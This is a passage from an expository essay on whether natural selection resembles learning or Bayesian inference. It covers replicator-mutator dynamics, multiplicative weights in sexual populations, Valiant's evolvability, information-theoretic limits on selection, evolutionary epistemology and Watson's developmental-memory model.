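τⱼ = Σₖ pⱼₖ (wₖ − wⱼ).

This is the average amount by which mutation changes the fitness of j's offspring, counting the unmutated ones as zero. In the example, τ is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for A and −0.005 for B.

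If the fitness of each type stays constant, the change in mean fitness from one generation to the next is

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + E[wτ]/w̄.

The first term is the contribution of selection. It depends on the variance in fitness, so it is zero when all types are equally fit and positive otherwise. The second term is the contribution of mutation, an average of τ weighted toward fitter parents because they have more offspring to mutate.

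For types A and B, the variance in fitness is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0225, so selection contributes 0.0225 / 1.05 = 0.0214. The average of wτ is 0.9 × 1 × 0.005 − 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.005 = 0.00375, so mutation contributes 0.00375 / 1.05 = 0.0036. Together they raise mean fitness by 0.025. Calculated directly, the new population's mean fitness is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 1.5 = 1.075, which is also 0.025 more than 1.05.

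Mutation raises mean fitness here only because most of the population is A, and A can't mutate into anything less fit. B eventually settles at about 97% of the population, where selection adds about 0.0048 each generation and mutation removes the same amount.

As Iacovacci says, his decomposition is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to divide the change in the average of any trait z into two parts:

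w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[w Δz].

The first part of the Price equation reflects the tendency of parents with more of the trait to leave more offspring, and the second reflects differences between parents and offspring. Setting the trait z equal to fitness gives Iacovacci's formula. The Price equation holds for any population as a matter of bookkeeping and doesn't identify causes. Iacovacci adds assumptions under which the second part measures the causal effect of mutation. He also shows that the result holds approximately when fitness depends slightly on the population's makeup and mutations are rare.

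This explains mutation as a cause well, but it is less convincing as an account of evolution as inference. Iacovacci writes that selection retains mutations whose effects are not negative. Yet a mutant's success depends on how its fitness compares with that of the whole population, not only with its parent's. In the population with a mean fitness of 1.05, if an A parent has a mutant offspring with a fitness of 1.02, the offspring is fitter than its parent, but the new type's share falls. A mutant offspring of a B parent with a fitness of 1.2 is less fit than its parent, yet its type's share rises. Iacovacci derives a rule in which a mutant's frequency depends on its fitness relative to its parent's, but he starts with a population where everyone else is of the parent's type, so comparing the mutant with its parent is the same as comparing it with the population.

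A biologist could measure many pairs of parents and offspring and infer what a mutation does. The population keeps no record of these differences.

### Tracking a changing state

Defenders of the Bayesian reading can reply that selection with mutation fails to match Bayesian inference only when the quantity being estimated never changes. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) shows that selection with mutation has the same form as Bayesian filtering, a standard method for estimating a state that changes between observations.

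Suppose the patient with the rash has a 1% chance of catching the infection overnight if healthy, and a 1% chance of recovering if ill. After seeing the rash, the doctor puts the probability of infection at 14.3%. She therefore predicts a probability of infection in the morning of 0.99 × 0.143 + 0.01 × 0.857 = 0.150, which is B's share after mutation. Akyıldız presents his result as an extension of the Bayesian reading, whereas Iacovacci cites it as evidence that the reading breaks down. The mathematics supports Akyıldız, because selection followed by mutation is a Bayesian update followed by a prediction.

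It is harder to say what the prediction is about. The doctor uses 1% because that is how often patients' conditions change. The mutation rate in the example is unrelated to how often the environment changes, and Iacovacci assumes that the environment never changes. A population in a constant environment therefore resembles a reasoner who always suspects that the truth has just changed. B never exceeds 97%, although it is the fitter type in every generation.

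Akyıldız thinks evolution on this view is more like tracking than learning, where learning means estimating the fixed parameters of a statistical model. A tracking filter usually forgets old observations quickly, but under pure selection every past generation continues to count. After 20 generations of the original fitnesses, B's share would be 99.7%. If the environment then reversed, so that A had a fitness of 1.5 and B a fitness of 1, A would regain the majority only in the 15th generation after the change. With 1% mutation, A would regain it in the eighth, because B would have reached only 97% and new A mutants would keep appearing.

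Forgetting can therefore be an advantage in a changing world. It is also compatible with learning in the ordinary sense, since someone who follows a moving target with a telescope learns where the target is now. But Akyıldız is right that a population can track its environment without having discovered any regularity in how the environment changes.

### Selection with sex

A gambler who follows several football tipsters can start by trusting them equally, then multiply the weight of each tipster's advice after every match according to how good it was. IST Austria's *Life as a kind of algorithm* (2014) uses this example to explain the multiplicative weights algorithm. Over a long season the gambler does almost as well as the best tipster, without having to know in advance who that will be. If x(a) is the weight of an option a, q(a) its latest payoff, q̄ the weighted average payoff and ε a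 small number that sets the speed, the new weight is

x′(a) = x(a) (1 + ε q(a)) / (1 + ε q̄).

This is the replicator equation with a fitness of 1 + εq(a), so asexual populations obey it. *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014) extended the connection to sexual populations. An earlier version of the argument, *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012), gives the details. In the model, the population is infinite and mates at random, each organism has one copy of each gene, and there is no mutation. Each gene is a player in a repeated game. Its options are its alleles, or variants, and an allele's weight is its share of the population. All the genes receive the same payoff, which comes from the organism's fitness.

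The argument requires weak selection, meaning that every combination of alleles has a fitness between 1 − s and 1 + s, for some very small s. Chastain and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that, under weak selection, the alleles of different genes soon become almost independent. Each allele's share then follows the multiplicative weights formula with ε equal to s.

Since sex breaks up combinations of alleles in every generation, an allele's success depends on its average fitness across the combinations it occurs in. Suppose one gene has alleles K1 and K2, and another has M1 and M2. An organism with K1 and M1 has a fitness of 1.02, one with K2 and M2 has 1.01, and the two mixed combinations have 0.99. K1 and M1 each start at a frequency of 20%. K1 usually occurs with M2, so its average fitness is 0.2 × 1.02 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.996. The average for K2 is 1.006. K1 therefore declines, and so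 does M1 for the same reason, until almost every organism has K2 and M2. In an asexual population, clones with K1 and M1 would have taken over, because they are the fittest.

The algorithm guarantees that each gene ends up with little "regret", which is the difference between the average fitness and what it would have been if the gene had used its best single allele from the start. *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Meir and Parkes, 2015) shows that regret over T generations is at most s² + ln(n)/T, where n is the number of alleles. With two alleles, s = 0.02 and 10,000 generations, the bound is less than 0.0005.

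The population can meet this guarantee without reaching the fittest combination of genes. Once nearly everyone has K2 and M2, neither gene has any regret, because K1 with M2 and K2 with M1 would both be worse. Both genes would do better if they changed together, but regret compares the options of one gene at a time. Meir and Parkes conclude that the population may end up at the worst of the local peaks in fitness, and warn against taking the 2014 result as a guarantee about average fitness.

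Meir and Parkes also found a gap in the 2014 paper's proof. The alleles of different genes do not stay exactly independent, and the theorem that keeps them close to independence requires selection to be weak compared with the rate at which sex reshuffles genes, a condition the paper doesn't discuss. Small errors can build up over many generations, so running the algorithm separately for each gene may give a different result from the population's actual evolution. Their repair, which works for any strength of selection, calculates each allele's payoff from the combinations that actually occur. The allele's share then follows the formula exactly, but the formula doesn't determine how the alleles combine.

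According to *Game changing mutation*, Chastain and colleagues did not show that the population settles down or that its fitness always rises. In *Making the most of potential*, Edhan, Hellman and Nehama (2021) prove that populations like those in the model settle on a single genotype at a local peak when each genotype's fitness is constant. They also show that however the environment varies, the population's long-run growth rate matches that of the genotype that would have been best overall.

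For clones, this last result follows without any learning theory. The best type's descendants are part of the population, so in the long run the population can't grow more slowly than they do. But the result compares the population only with the best single type. Suppose type A leaves four offspring in wet years and one in dry years, type B does the opposite, and wet and dry years alternate. Either type alone doubles each year on average, and the result guarantees only that rate, although a lineage that switched type every year to match the weather would quadruple.

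Papadimitriou, one of Chastain's co-authors, believes that part of the role of sex is to carry out the algorithm, though Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of Life* (2014) reported that he had not proved this mathematically. Asexual populations count against this view because they also carry out the algorithm, with the whole genome as the single player. The algorithm alone therefore can't explain why so many organisms reproduce sexually. A commentary by the biologist Nick Barton and two colleagues, which IST Austria summarises, treats the result as one of several equivalent descriptions of selection, much as physicists can describe motion by Newton's laws or by the principle of least action. A new description can suggest new theorems, but it doesn't give selection a purpose.

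### What selection can learn in a reasonable time

The replicator equation describes how shares change among types that already exist. It does not show whether selection can reach a complicated adaptation in a realistic amount of time. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2009) addressed this question in *Evolvability* by treating evolution as a restricted kind of learning and studying what it can learn efficiently.

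Suppose a cell can detect which of n chemicals are present and has to decide whether to make an enzyme. The ideal function f specifies the best response to every combination of chemicals, and the cell's genes produce some actual response r. Both take the value +1 for making the enzyme and −1 for not making it. Valiant measures performance by the average of their product over the conditions x that the cell encounters, which have a distribution D:

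Perf(r) = E_D[f(x) r(x)].

A cell that always responds correctly scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0. In each generation, the current genome produces a limited number of mutants, each tested in a limited number of conditions. If some mutants do noticeably better than the current genome, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that does about equally well replaces it.

For a given D, a class of functions is evolvable in Valiant's sense if, under some mutation scheme, the process reaches a performance of at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − ε for every ideal function in the class, every starting genome and every small error ε. The numbers of generations, mutants and tests must all be bounded by a polynomial in n and 1/ε, which keeps them manageable as n grows. When n goes from 10 to 100, n² rises from 100 to 10,000, while 2ⁿ rises from about a thousand to a number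 with 31 digits.

Suppose there are three chemicals, all combinations are equally common, and the enzyme is useful only when the first two are both present. A cell that responds to the third chemical scores 0, one that responds to the first scores 0.5, and one that requires both the first and the second scores 1. Each step towards the ideal function raises the score, so selection can keep partial successes, as in Ashby's example of the wheels. Valiant proved that functions requiring every chemical in some set to be present are evolvable in his sense when all combinations are equally common.

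In *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms*, Vitaly Feldman (2008) proved that a class of functions is evolvable in Valiant's sense if and only if a learner can learn it efficiently from what he called correlational queries. A learner using these queries can only propose a response rule φ and receive an approximate value for its correlation with the ideal function f, E_D[f(x) φ(x)]. The learner never sees an individual case with its correct answer.

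One half of the proof is straightforward. A mutant's performance is a correlation with the ideal function, so a learner who can query correlations can imitate evolution by querying each mutant's performance. For the other half, Feldman showed that evolution can imitate the learner by designing mutations that add a small amount of the rule φ to the current response. If φ correlates well enough with the ideal function, these mutations are beneficial and one of them spreads. If not, a neutral mutation takes over. The surviving genome thus contains the answer to the query, and the next mutations depend on it.

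This result covers many known learning algorithms, because they need only correlations or can be rewritten to use them. But it shows only that a suitable scheme of mutation exists. Feldman built his scheme around the algorithm he wanted to imitate, and there is no reason to expect a real genome to mutate that way. Evolvability in Valiant's sense also depends on the conditions that organisms meet. Feldman (2011) later proved that no single scheme can work for every distribution of conditions, even for evolving functions that require a set of chemicals to be present.

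The theorem also rules out some functions, such as parity functions. A parity function is +1 when an odd number of the chemicals in a particular set are present, and −1 otherwise. Suppose there are 50 chemicals, all combinations are equally common, and the set contains 25 of them. A cell that responds to the parity of 24 of the right chemicals is correct exactly half the time, and so is a cell that responds to the parity of the other 25. Selection therefore has no partial successes to keep, as with the combination lock.

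Other kinds of response hardly help. There are 2⁵⁰ parity functions of 50 chemicals, or about a million billion. For any response rule, the squares of its correlations with all of them add up to 1, so no rule can have a correlation of at least 0.01 with more than 10,000 of them. Almost every mutant will therefore score about zero, whichever parity function is ideal.

This is a limit on selection, not on learning in general, because parity is easy to learn from individual cases. Each combination of chemicals, together with the correct response, gives an equation about which chemicals belong to the set. With about sixty examples, a person can usually solve the equations by hand and find the set exactly. Natural selection can't use the separate cases in this way because it acts only on how well an organism does overall, although it did produce people who can.

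## How much information selection accumulates, and whether it is knowledge

Selection acts only on how well organisms do overall, which limits how much information it can add to a genome in one generation. Biologists have tried to express this limit in bits, the unit of information in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, as when you learn whether a playing card is red or black.

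### Bits per fixation

An allele, or variant of a gene, reaches fixation when every member of a population carries it. If an allele at frequency p doesn't affect fitness, chance will eventually fix or eliminate it, and the probability of fixation is p. If the allele is instead beneficial and selection makes its fixation certain, selection has brought about an outcome that would otherwise have had probability p. In information theory, the surprise of such an outcome is log₂(1/p) bits, so the fixation adds that many bits of information.

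An allele that starts at a frequency of 1/1024 therefore adds 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, and one that starts at 1/2 adds 1 bit. *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post that collects older results of this kind, gives the same quantity as −ln p nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

The strength of selection affects only how long this takes. Suppose the population is haploid, so each individual has one copy of each gene, and carriers of the allele leave 1% more offspring than the rest. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.01 in every generation. It starts at 1 to 1,023, and it must reach 1,023 to 1 for the allele's frequency to be 1023/1024. The number of generations is

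t = 2 ln 1023 / ln 1.01 ≈ 1,393.

With a 2% advantage, it takes about 700 generations, and the gain is still 10 bits. In the slower case, this one gene gains about 0.007 bits per generation on average, but selection can act on many genes at once.

The calculation ignores chance, which matters a great deal if the 1/1024 is a single mutant in a population of 1,024. With a 1% advantage, such a mutant has only about a 2% chance of becoming fixed. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, give a formula that allows for this. If N is the size of the population and F is the probability of fixation under selection, the information is

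F log₂(NF) + (1 − F) log₂(N(1 − F)/(N − 1)).

When fixation is certain, this gives log₂ N, or 10 bits in the example. When F is 2%, it gives about 0.06 bits. When F is 1/N, as it is for a neutral allele, it gives zero, because selection has made no difference.

The formula is one case of their general definition, which compares evolution under selection with what would have happened without it. If ψ(u) is the probability of an outcome u with selection and φ(u) is its probability without, then

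D = Σ ψ(u) log₂(ψ(u)/φ(u)).

The outcome can be the make-up of the whole population, the DNA of a randomly chosen member, or one of that member's traits, such as size. On this definition, a sequence contains a lot of information if evolution would produce it again under the same conditions, and very little if a second run would probably produce something else.

### Kimura's estimate

The geneticist Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, estimated how much genetic information natural selection had accumulated since the beginning of the Cambrian, which he put at 500 million years ago. He started from the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better allele replaces another. As the better allele spreads, the population's mean fitness is below that of the allele's carriers. In a large haploid population,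 this shortfall adds up to about ln(1/p) by the time the allele is fixed, where p is the allele's starting frequency. Stronger selection makes the shortfall larger in each generation but ends it sooner, so the total depends little on the strength of selection.

Since ln(1/p) is 0.693 times log₂(1/p), each bit requires a load of 0.693. Kimura derived a load of 0.199 per generation from a theoretical "principle of minimum genetic load". This corresponds to about 0.29 bits per generation. His total for the 500 million years was of the order of 10⁸ bits, which is 12.5 megabytes, or less than 2% of the capacity of a sequence as long as the human genome.

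Kimura thought this figure must represent the improved organisation of higher animals compared with their Cambrian ancestors, but the calculation doesn't support such a strong claim. For example, selection might replace allele A with allele B when the climate changes, then replace B with A when it changes back. If each replacement starts from a frequency of 1/1024, the total goes up by 20 bits, even though the lineage ends with the allele it began with.

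### Sexual and asexual populations

The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999, and again in a 2003 textbook, that sexual populations can gain information much faster than this. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, describes MacKay's model to argue against it. In the model, each genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. In every generation the population doubles and only the fitter half survives to breed.

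Suppose each genome has G = 10,000 positions, each equally likely to be good or bad at first. Individuals average 5,000 good positions, with a standard deviation of √G/2 = 50. The fitter half average about 5,040. When they mate, recombination shuffles their genes, so their children still vary widely and selection can make a similar gain in the next generation. MacKay concluded that a sexual population can gain of the order of √G bits per generation.

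Without recombination, the variation soon runs out. In a population of 1,000 clones that loses its less fit half in every generation, the descendants of the fittest clone make up the whole population after about ten generations. Further progress then depends on new mutations, and MacKay found that the population gains at most about one bit per generation.

MacKay's count of good positions differs from the measure of information used above. After the first generation, each position has a 50.4% chance of being good instead of 50%, which is less than half a bit for the whole genome by Hledík and colleagues' definition. But if the population keeps improving like this, nearly every position will be good within a few hundred generations, so the average gain is still tens of bits per generation.

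Worden had published a much lower limit in 1995. If each mating pair has n offspring on average, his limit is about log₂(n/2) bits per generation in the long run, or one bit when n is four. He counts information in traits, so a population with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed members gains one bit if it becomes entirely blue-eyed. He calculates that MacKay's result would allow up to 10,000 bits per generation for a human genome, which he puts at about 10⁸ bits.

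Worden calls MacKay's assumption that fitness is a sum of small effects so unrealistic that the results don't apply to any real organism. For example, a chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes, so he thinks fitness is at least more like a product than a sum. But a product need not change MacKay's conclusion. If every good position multiplied fitness by 1.01, the individuals with the most good positions would still be the fittest, and the same half would survive. The objection is much stronger where one fault makes everything else useless, as it can in protein folding. Hledík and colleagues note that many other traits depend on many genes with small effects. MacKay's model is more plausible for these traits.

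### A general limit

Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that applies to both sexual and asexual populations and does not require effects on fitness to add up. They measure the cost of selection by how far it biases the choice of parents:

C = Σ x_g ŵ_g log₂ ŵ_g,

where x_g is the share of genotype g and ŵ_g is its fitness divided by the population's mean fitness. The expected gain in information in one generation is at most kNC. Here k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction if selection affects the choice of both parents. In a population of 10,000 clones, half of them with a 1% advantage, C is about 0.000018 bits, so the limit is about 0.18 bits per generation.

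The limit is proportional to the population size, N, because selection slightly biases the draw of a parent for each of the 10,000 individuals in the next generation. Kimura's and Worden's limits have no factor of N because they come from models without chance, where selection has to produce an outcome that would otherwise be very unlikely.

Suppose that in a population of 1,024, only carriers of a new mutation can reproduce. The mutation becomes fixed in one generation, which adds 10 bits at a cost of 10, or one bit per unit of cost. When selection is very weak, the gain can approach N bits per unit of cost, where N is the population size. Much of the effect of strong selection is on the path a population takes, such as how quickly an allele spreads, which adds nothing to the final information.

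Under favourable assumptions, the limit would allow selection to accumulate 6 × 10⁸ bits, 10% of the maximum for the human genome, in about a million generations. These assumptions are an effective population of about 10,000, sexual reproduction and a cost of 0.03 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues think selection is unlikely to have accumulated this much, because some selection was probably strong and costly, and selection could have reversed some of its earlier effects.

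### What mutation and chance remove

Copying errors limit how much information a population can keep. Suppose a genome has L essential positions and each mutates with probability μ each generation. The fraction of offspring with no new errors at these positions is then about e^(−μL). If μL is 1, this is 37%. If μL is 10, it is about one in 22,000, so a parent would need about that many offspring to expect one perfect copy. Early work therefore estimated that selection could maintain about 1/μ positions.

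Recombination helps because, when two parents have errors in different genes, their child can inherit the good version of both. Without recombination, a population cannot maintain more than about ln(N)/μ bits, however strong selection is, according to a result by Watkins that Hledík and colleagues cite.

In a small population, chance can also overwhelm a slight advantage. Consider a gene with two alleles, where mutation is rare and equally likely in both directions, and one allele has an advantage s. When Ns is well below 1, where N is the population size, selection maintains about (Ns)²/(2 ln 2) bits. If the advantage is 0.1%, selection maintains about 0.007 bits at this gene in a population of 100, and nearly one full bit in a population of 10,000.

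Many weakly selected genes can together hold a lot of information. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 haploid individuals with 1,000 genes, in which each good allele raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained only 0.088 bits per gene, which corresponds to having the good allele about two thirds of the time instead of half, but the total across all the genes was 88 bits. Per unit of cost, this was about fifty times what strong selection could maintain at the same mutation rate. How much information a real genome can maintain at a given cost is an open problem.

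Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that physical limits on repairing errors restrict how fast information can pass from the environment to the genome. He argues that evolved mechanisms of learning can overcome this restriction, but that organisms still can't be more complex than the environment that selects them.

### Information about the environment

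One shortcut for estimating how much information selection has accumulated is to count the positions where it removes mutations and allow two bits for each, since there are four possible nucleotides. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, apply this to the human genome. At least 7% of the sequence is under this kind of selection, which would give 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 average-length English books.

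They then show why the shortcut is unreliable. In one extreme model, changing any position in the genome alters the effect of a change at every other position. A population that starts with a random genome of five million positions needs only about 17 beneficial mutations to reach a point where every possible single change would be harmful. Selection then protects every position, so the count gives ten million bits, even though nearly the whole sequence is still the original random one.

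Peck and Waxman instead measure how much the theory of natural selection reduces uncertainty about an organism, given the fitness of each possible type in its environment. You can infer from a cactus that its surroundings are dry, and dry surroundings make cacti more likely. Their measure is therefore closer to information about something, but it doesn't measure usefulness. Two alleles may each add 10 bits even if one prevents a fatal disease and the other slightly improves digestion. *The fitness value of information* (2009) distinguishes the amount of information from its value but argues that natural selection links the two.

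### The argument that adaptations are knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper, the zoologist Konrad Lorenz and Donald Campbell all held that evolution produces knowledge. Lorenz pointed out that a fish's fins suit the water before the fish has hatched. Popper compared inherited organs and expectations to theories that have so far survived criticism, and Campbell saw both evolution and science as blind variation and selective retention. Their argument has roughly four premises:

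1. Adaptations fit the environment.
2. They fit it because the environment tested earlier variants and the failures died out.
3. They guide what organisms do later.
4. Whatever fits the environment because of past tests, and guides later behaviour, is knowledge.

The four premises imply that adaptations are knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an even broader view within evolutionary epistemology, that any relation between an organism and its environment is a knowledge relation, whether or not the organism has language. The four-premise argument is easier to test because it sets conditions that some relations don't meet.

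### Fit and correlation

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but it covers only part of what a genome contains. Kimura (1991), in *The neutral theory of molecular evolution*, argued that chance fixation of neutral mutants accounts for the overwhelming majority of evolutionary change at the molecular level. If so, we can learn little about how two species live from most of the differences in their DNA. The argument is about adaptations, so this doesn't refute it, but it does mean we can't assume that a given stretch of DNA stores knowledge.

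Correlation with the environment is also too weak to count as knowledge. By Peck and Waxman's measure, a cactus provides about as much information about the desert as the desert does about the cactus, yet nobody thinks the desert knows about cacti. Tree rings are correlated with past rainfall, but they don't mean anything to the tree. A narrow ring in a wet year is only an exception to the correlation, not an error in the way that a false belief about rainfall is. The argument that selection accumulates knowledge therefore has to rest on its other premises.

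### What the tests reward

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a species of sea moss, a colonial animal that grows spines when it detects a chemical from predatory sea slugs. A colony does better without spines when no slugs are nearby.

Suppose slugs are present 10% of the time. Growing spines gains a colony 5 units of fitness when slugs are present and wastes 1 unit when they are not. Because its detector is imperfect, the colony grows spines 80% of the time when slugs are present and 20% of the time when they are absent. Its average gain is 0.1 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.40 and its average waste is 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18. It therefore does better than a colony that never grows spines, and much better than one that always does.

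But about 70% of this colony's alarms are false, because slugs are rare and missing one does more harm than a false alarm. Selection favours the response because it helps the colony survive, even though slugs are usually absent when it occurs. A defender of the second premise can say that the colony knows how to respond but has learned nothing reliable about any particular occasion. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the knowledge more like a skill than a true belief.

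The bacteria in Luria and Delbrück's experiment raise a different problem. A cell that became resistant by chance before it met the virus was already suited to an environment containing the virus, but its resistance had not been tested. By the second premise, that resistance was a lucky accident before the virus killed the other cells and knowledge afterward, even though the surviving cell's DNA had not changed.

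A person's lucky guess can also become knowledge, but only when the person learns something that supports it. The resistant cell learned nothing, but the population came to consist of resistant cells, so it makes more sense to attribute any new knowledge to the population than to the cell.

### Fodor's objection

If the sea moss's response is knowledge, it must be knowledge of something. Slugs and their chemical have always occurred together, so colonies that responded to one also responded to the other. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued that natural selection cannot distinguish between traits that always occur together. He developed the objection with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010).

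A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Every animal with a heart that pumps has one that thumps, so the two traits are associated with the same number of offspring. Biologists nevertheless say that selection favoured hearts for pumping. To justify this, they have to consider what would happen if an animal had one trait without the other, such as a heart that pumped silently. A breeder can think about that possibility and select accordingly, but natural selection has no mind and acts only on the animals that exist. Fodor added that general laws about which traits are advantageous could not make this distinction either, because the effects of a trait depend too much on its circumstances.

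The usual reply to Fodor relies on the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it. There is selection of every trait that becomes more common, but selection for only those that cause the success. If a heavy red brick breaks a window, its weight explains the damage, not its colour. This would be true even if every heavy brick were red, and it doesn't depend on anyone imagining a heavy blue one. Likewise, the heart's pumping carries oxygen to the tissues, not its thumping. Fodor is right that selection doesn't consider possible animals, but one trait rather than the other can still be the cause of survival.

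Some philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, use this history of causes to explain meaning. Roughly, a response's function is to produce the effect that led selection to preserve it, and its meaning depends on that function. The account can explain error, because a response can fail to perform its function. The sea moss's response persisted because spines protected colonies from slugs, and growing spines brought no benefit when the chemical was present without slugs. One can therefore say that the response is to slugs rather than to the chemical.

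This doesn't remove all the ambiguity. "Slugs" and "animals that eat sea moss" may have described the same creatures for as long as the response has existed, and both descriptions explain equally well why spines helped. Philosophers who accept selected functions still disagree about such cases. When a frog snaps at a fly, Millikan would say the signal in its brain means food, whereas Neander would say it means something small, dark and moving. So Fodor's objection fails as an argument against selection for traits, but it shows that selection may not settle exactly what an adaptation is about.

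### Guidance without belief

*The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011) starts from the everyday idea of information as something that aids decisions, and holds that appropriate decisions need it however it is stored. The sea moss fits this description well. Its inherited rule links the chemical to the spines, and the chemical indicates whether slugs are likely to be nearby. The thick skin of a cactus fits less well, since it slows water loss whatever the plant does. Saying that the cactus's genes guide the skin's growth stretches "behaviour" to include building the body. The third premise is more plausible for reflexes and preferences than for adaptations in general.

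The fourth premise is the most controversial. Philosophers have traditionally held that knowing something requires believing it and having some justification for it. Nobody believes what the sea moss's genome stores. A biologist who sequenced the genome might come to believe that the species has faced predators, but that knowledge would belong to the biologist, and the spines worked just as well before anyone knew about them.

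Popper denied that knowledge needs a knower. He distinguished subjective knowledge, which is a state of someone's mind, from objective knowledge, such as the contents of books and theories. If a computer printed logarithm tables that nobody ever read, Popper thought the tables would still contain knowledge, because someone could read and understand them. A genome could contain knowledge in the same way.

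The comparison is weak because logarithm tables are about numbers only because people designed the notation and the program that printed them, whereas a genome has no author. Anyone who holds that a genome contains knowledge has to explain its meaning in some other way, and the functions it was selected for are the best candidate. But Popper's reply shows that the lack of a believer doesn't settle the question, since many people would agree that a library contains knowledge even when nobody is in it.

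Justification is harder to replace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that epistemology concerns what people ought to believe, whereas evolutionary accounts describe only how organisms came to have their abilities. Campbell seems to have accepted this distinction and regarded his theory as a complement to traditional epistemology. Surviving a test is the nearest thing to justification that an adaptation has, but the false alarms of the sea moss show that an adaptation can survive without being accurate. Many adaptations count as knowledge if the word means a tested and useful fit with the environment, which makes the fourth premise true by definition, but they do not if it means justified true belief.

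### When the slugs have gone

Suppose the slugs die out and a harmless snail that releases the same chemical moves in. The sea moss still grows spines, which take resources to grow but no longer protect it. The response has the same history of tests and still guides growth, but it no longer fits the environment. By the argument's premises, it has stopped being knowledge, although the sea moss has not changed. Human knowledge can lapse in the same way. Someone who knows that a shop opens on Sundays no longer knows it once the owner starts closing on Sundays.

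Calling the response false knowledge is a contradiction in ordinary usage, because nobody can know something that isn't true. If the function of the response is to protect against slugs, the spines that grow when a snail passes are better called an error. Popper used "knowledge" more broadly. He regarded all scientific knowledge as conjectural, and still counted Newton's mechanics as knowledge after physicists had found where it fails. By that standard, the response could be a conjecture that survived many tests and has now failed one.

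Without the snail, the chemical would disappear along with the slugs, and the sea moss would rarely grow spines. It would still have an inherited rule for dealing with slugs, but almost no chance to misapply it. A cactus's thick skin is always useless in a damp greenhouse, but it isn't an error either, because it doesn't grow in response to a sign of drought that the plant could get wrong.

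## Whether evolution gets better at producing useful variation

Generalising means using past cases to deal with a new one. A child who has worked out how to add from twenty sums can solve a new sum, which she couldn't do if she had only memorised the twenty answers. The sea moss's response to slugs is more like a memorised answer, because it helps only with slugs.

For a lineage, a new case is an environment it has never been in. The lineage would generalise if past selection had made it more evolvable there, meaning better able to produce heritable variation that selection can use. (Valiant's definition of "evolvable" is narrower and mathematical.) The obvious objection is that selection has no foresight. A change in development will not spread now just because it would help an animal's distant descendants survive an ice age.

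### Adjusting a model instead of a solution

Richard Watson, a computer scientist, and Eörs Szathmáry, a biologist, answered this objection in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016). Watson summarises the argument in the University of Southampton's *Is evolution more intelligent than we thought?* (2016). Evolutionary theory shows that random variation and selection are enough for gradual improvement, and learning theory shows that such improvement is enough for a system to behave intelligently. Evolution may therefore share some of the abilities of learning systems, such as anticipating what will be useful. Learning systems do this by finding regularities in past experience, so they don't need to see the future.

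The second step depends on what gradual improvement acts on. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) explain in *Evolutionary Connectionism* that simple optimisation improves a solution directly, whereas learning improves a model of what good solutions have in common. For example, selection might lengthen each of an animal's four legs through separate mutations, or it might change development so that one mutation lengthens all four. The animal would look the same either way, but in the second case its descendants could evolve shorter legs without becoming lopsided. Their development would contain a model in the loose sense, because it would respond to mutations as if it predicted that legs need to match.

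Watson and Szathmáry applied the argument to relations between species and to reproduction, as well as to development. Suppose two species are often abundant in the same place. Individuals that compete less with the other species do better, so the two species become more likely to be abundant together. Watson and colleagues compare this with a kind of learning that strengthens whatever happens often, whether or not it is good, so the community as a whole does not necessarily benefit.

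### A gene network with a memory

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons are active together. An artificial network that follows this rule can store several patterns and reconstruct one from a fragment. Watson, Wagner and colleagues found in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"* (2014) that natural selection can change the interactions between genes in the same way.

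In their model, an organism inherits a list G of starting gene activities and a table B of how strongly each gene raises or lowers the activity of the others. Development starts with the activities P equal to G and repeats the step

P(t + 1) = P(t) + σ(B P(t)) − 0.2 P(t).

The function σ keeps the influence on each gene between −1 and 1, and the last term makes activity decay. The final activities are the adult's traits, and fitness depends on how well they match a target that the environment sets. G mutates much faster than B.

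In one experiment, the organisms had eight traits, and the target switched every 2,000 generations between + + − − − + − + and + − + − + − − −. The second and sixth traits match each other in both targets. When both should be high, a mutation that makes the second gene raise the sixth brings the organism closer to the target. When both should be low, low activity in the second gene lowers the sixth through the same link, which also helps. Selection therefore strengthens this link in both environments. The second and third traits always have opposite signs, so selection makes the link between them negative. The first and second match in one target and differ in the other, so selection in each environment tends to undo the changes it made to their link in the previous one.

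After 800,000 generations, B resembled the table that Hebb's rule produces, and development from random starting activities usually led to a form that had been successful before. Mutations in G were still blind in Donald Campbell's sense, but the adult forms they produced were no longer a random sample of possible forms.

Watson and colleagues also found that development could restore a whole adult form from a partial or corrupted embryo. In one test, the traits were the 1,764 pixels of two portraits, one of Darwin and one of Hebb. *Reimplementation of "The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and Developmental Memory"*, an independent repeat, confirmed that a few pixels could be enough to restore a portrait. However, shifting Hebb's portrait two pixels to the side spoiled the result, and most random starting points then led to Darwin's portrait.

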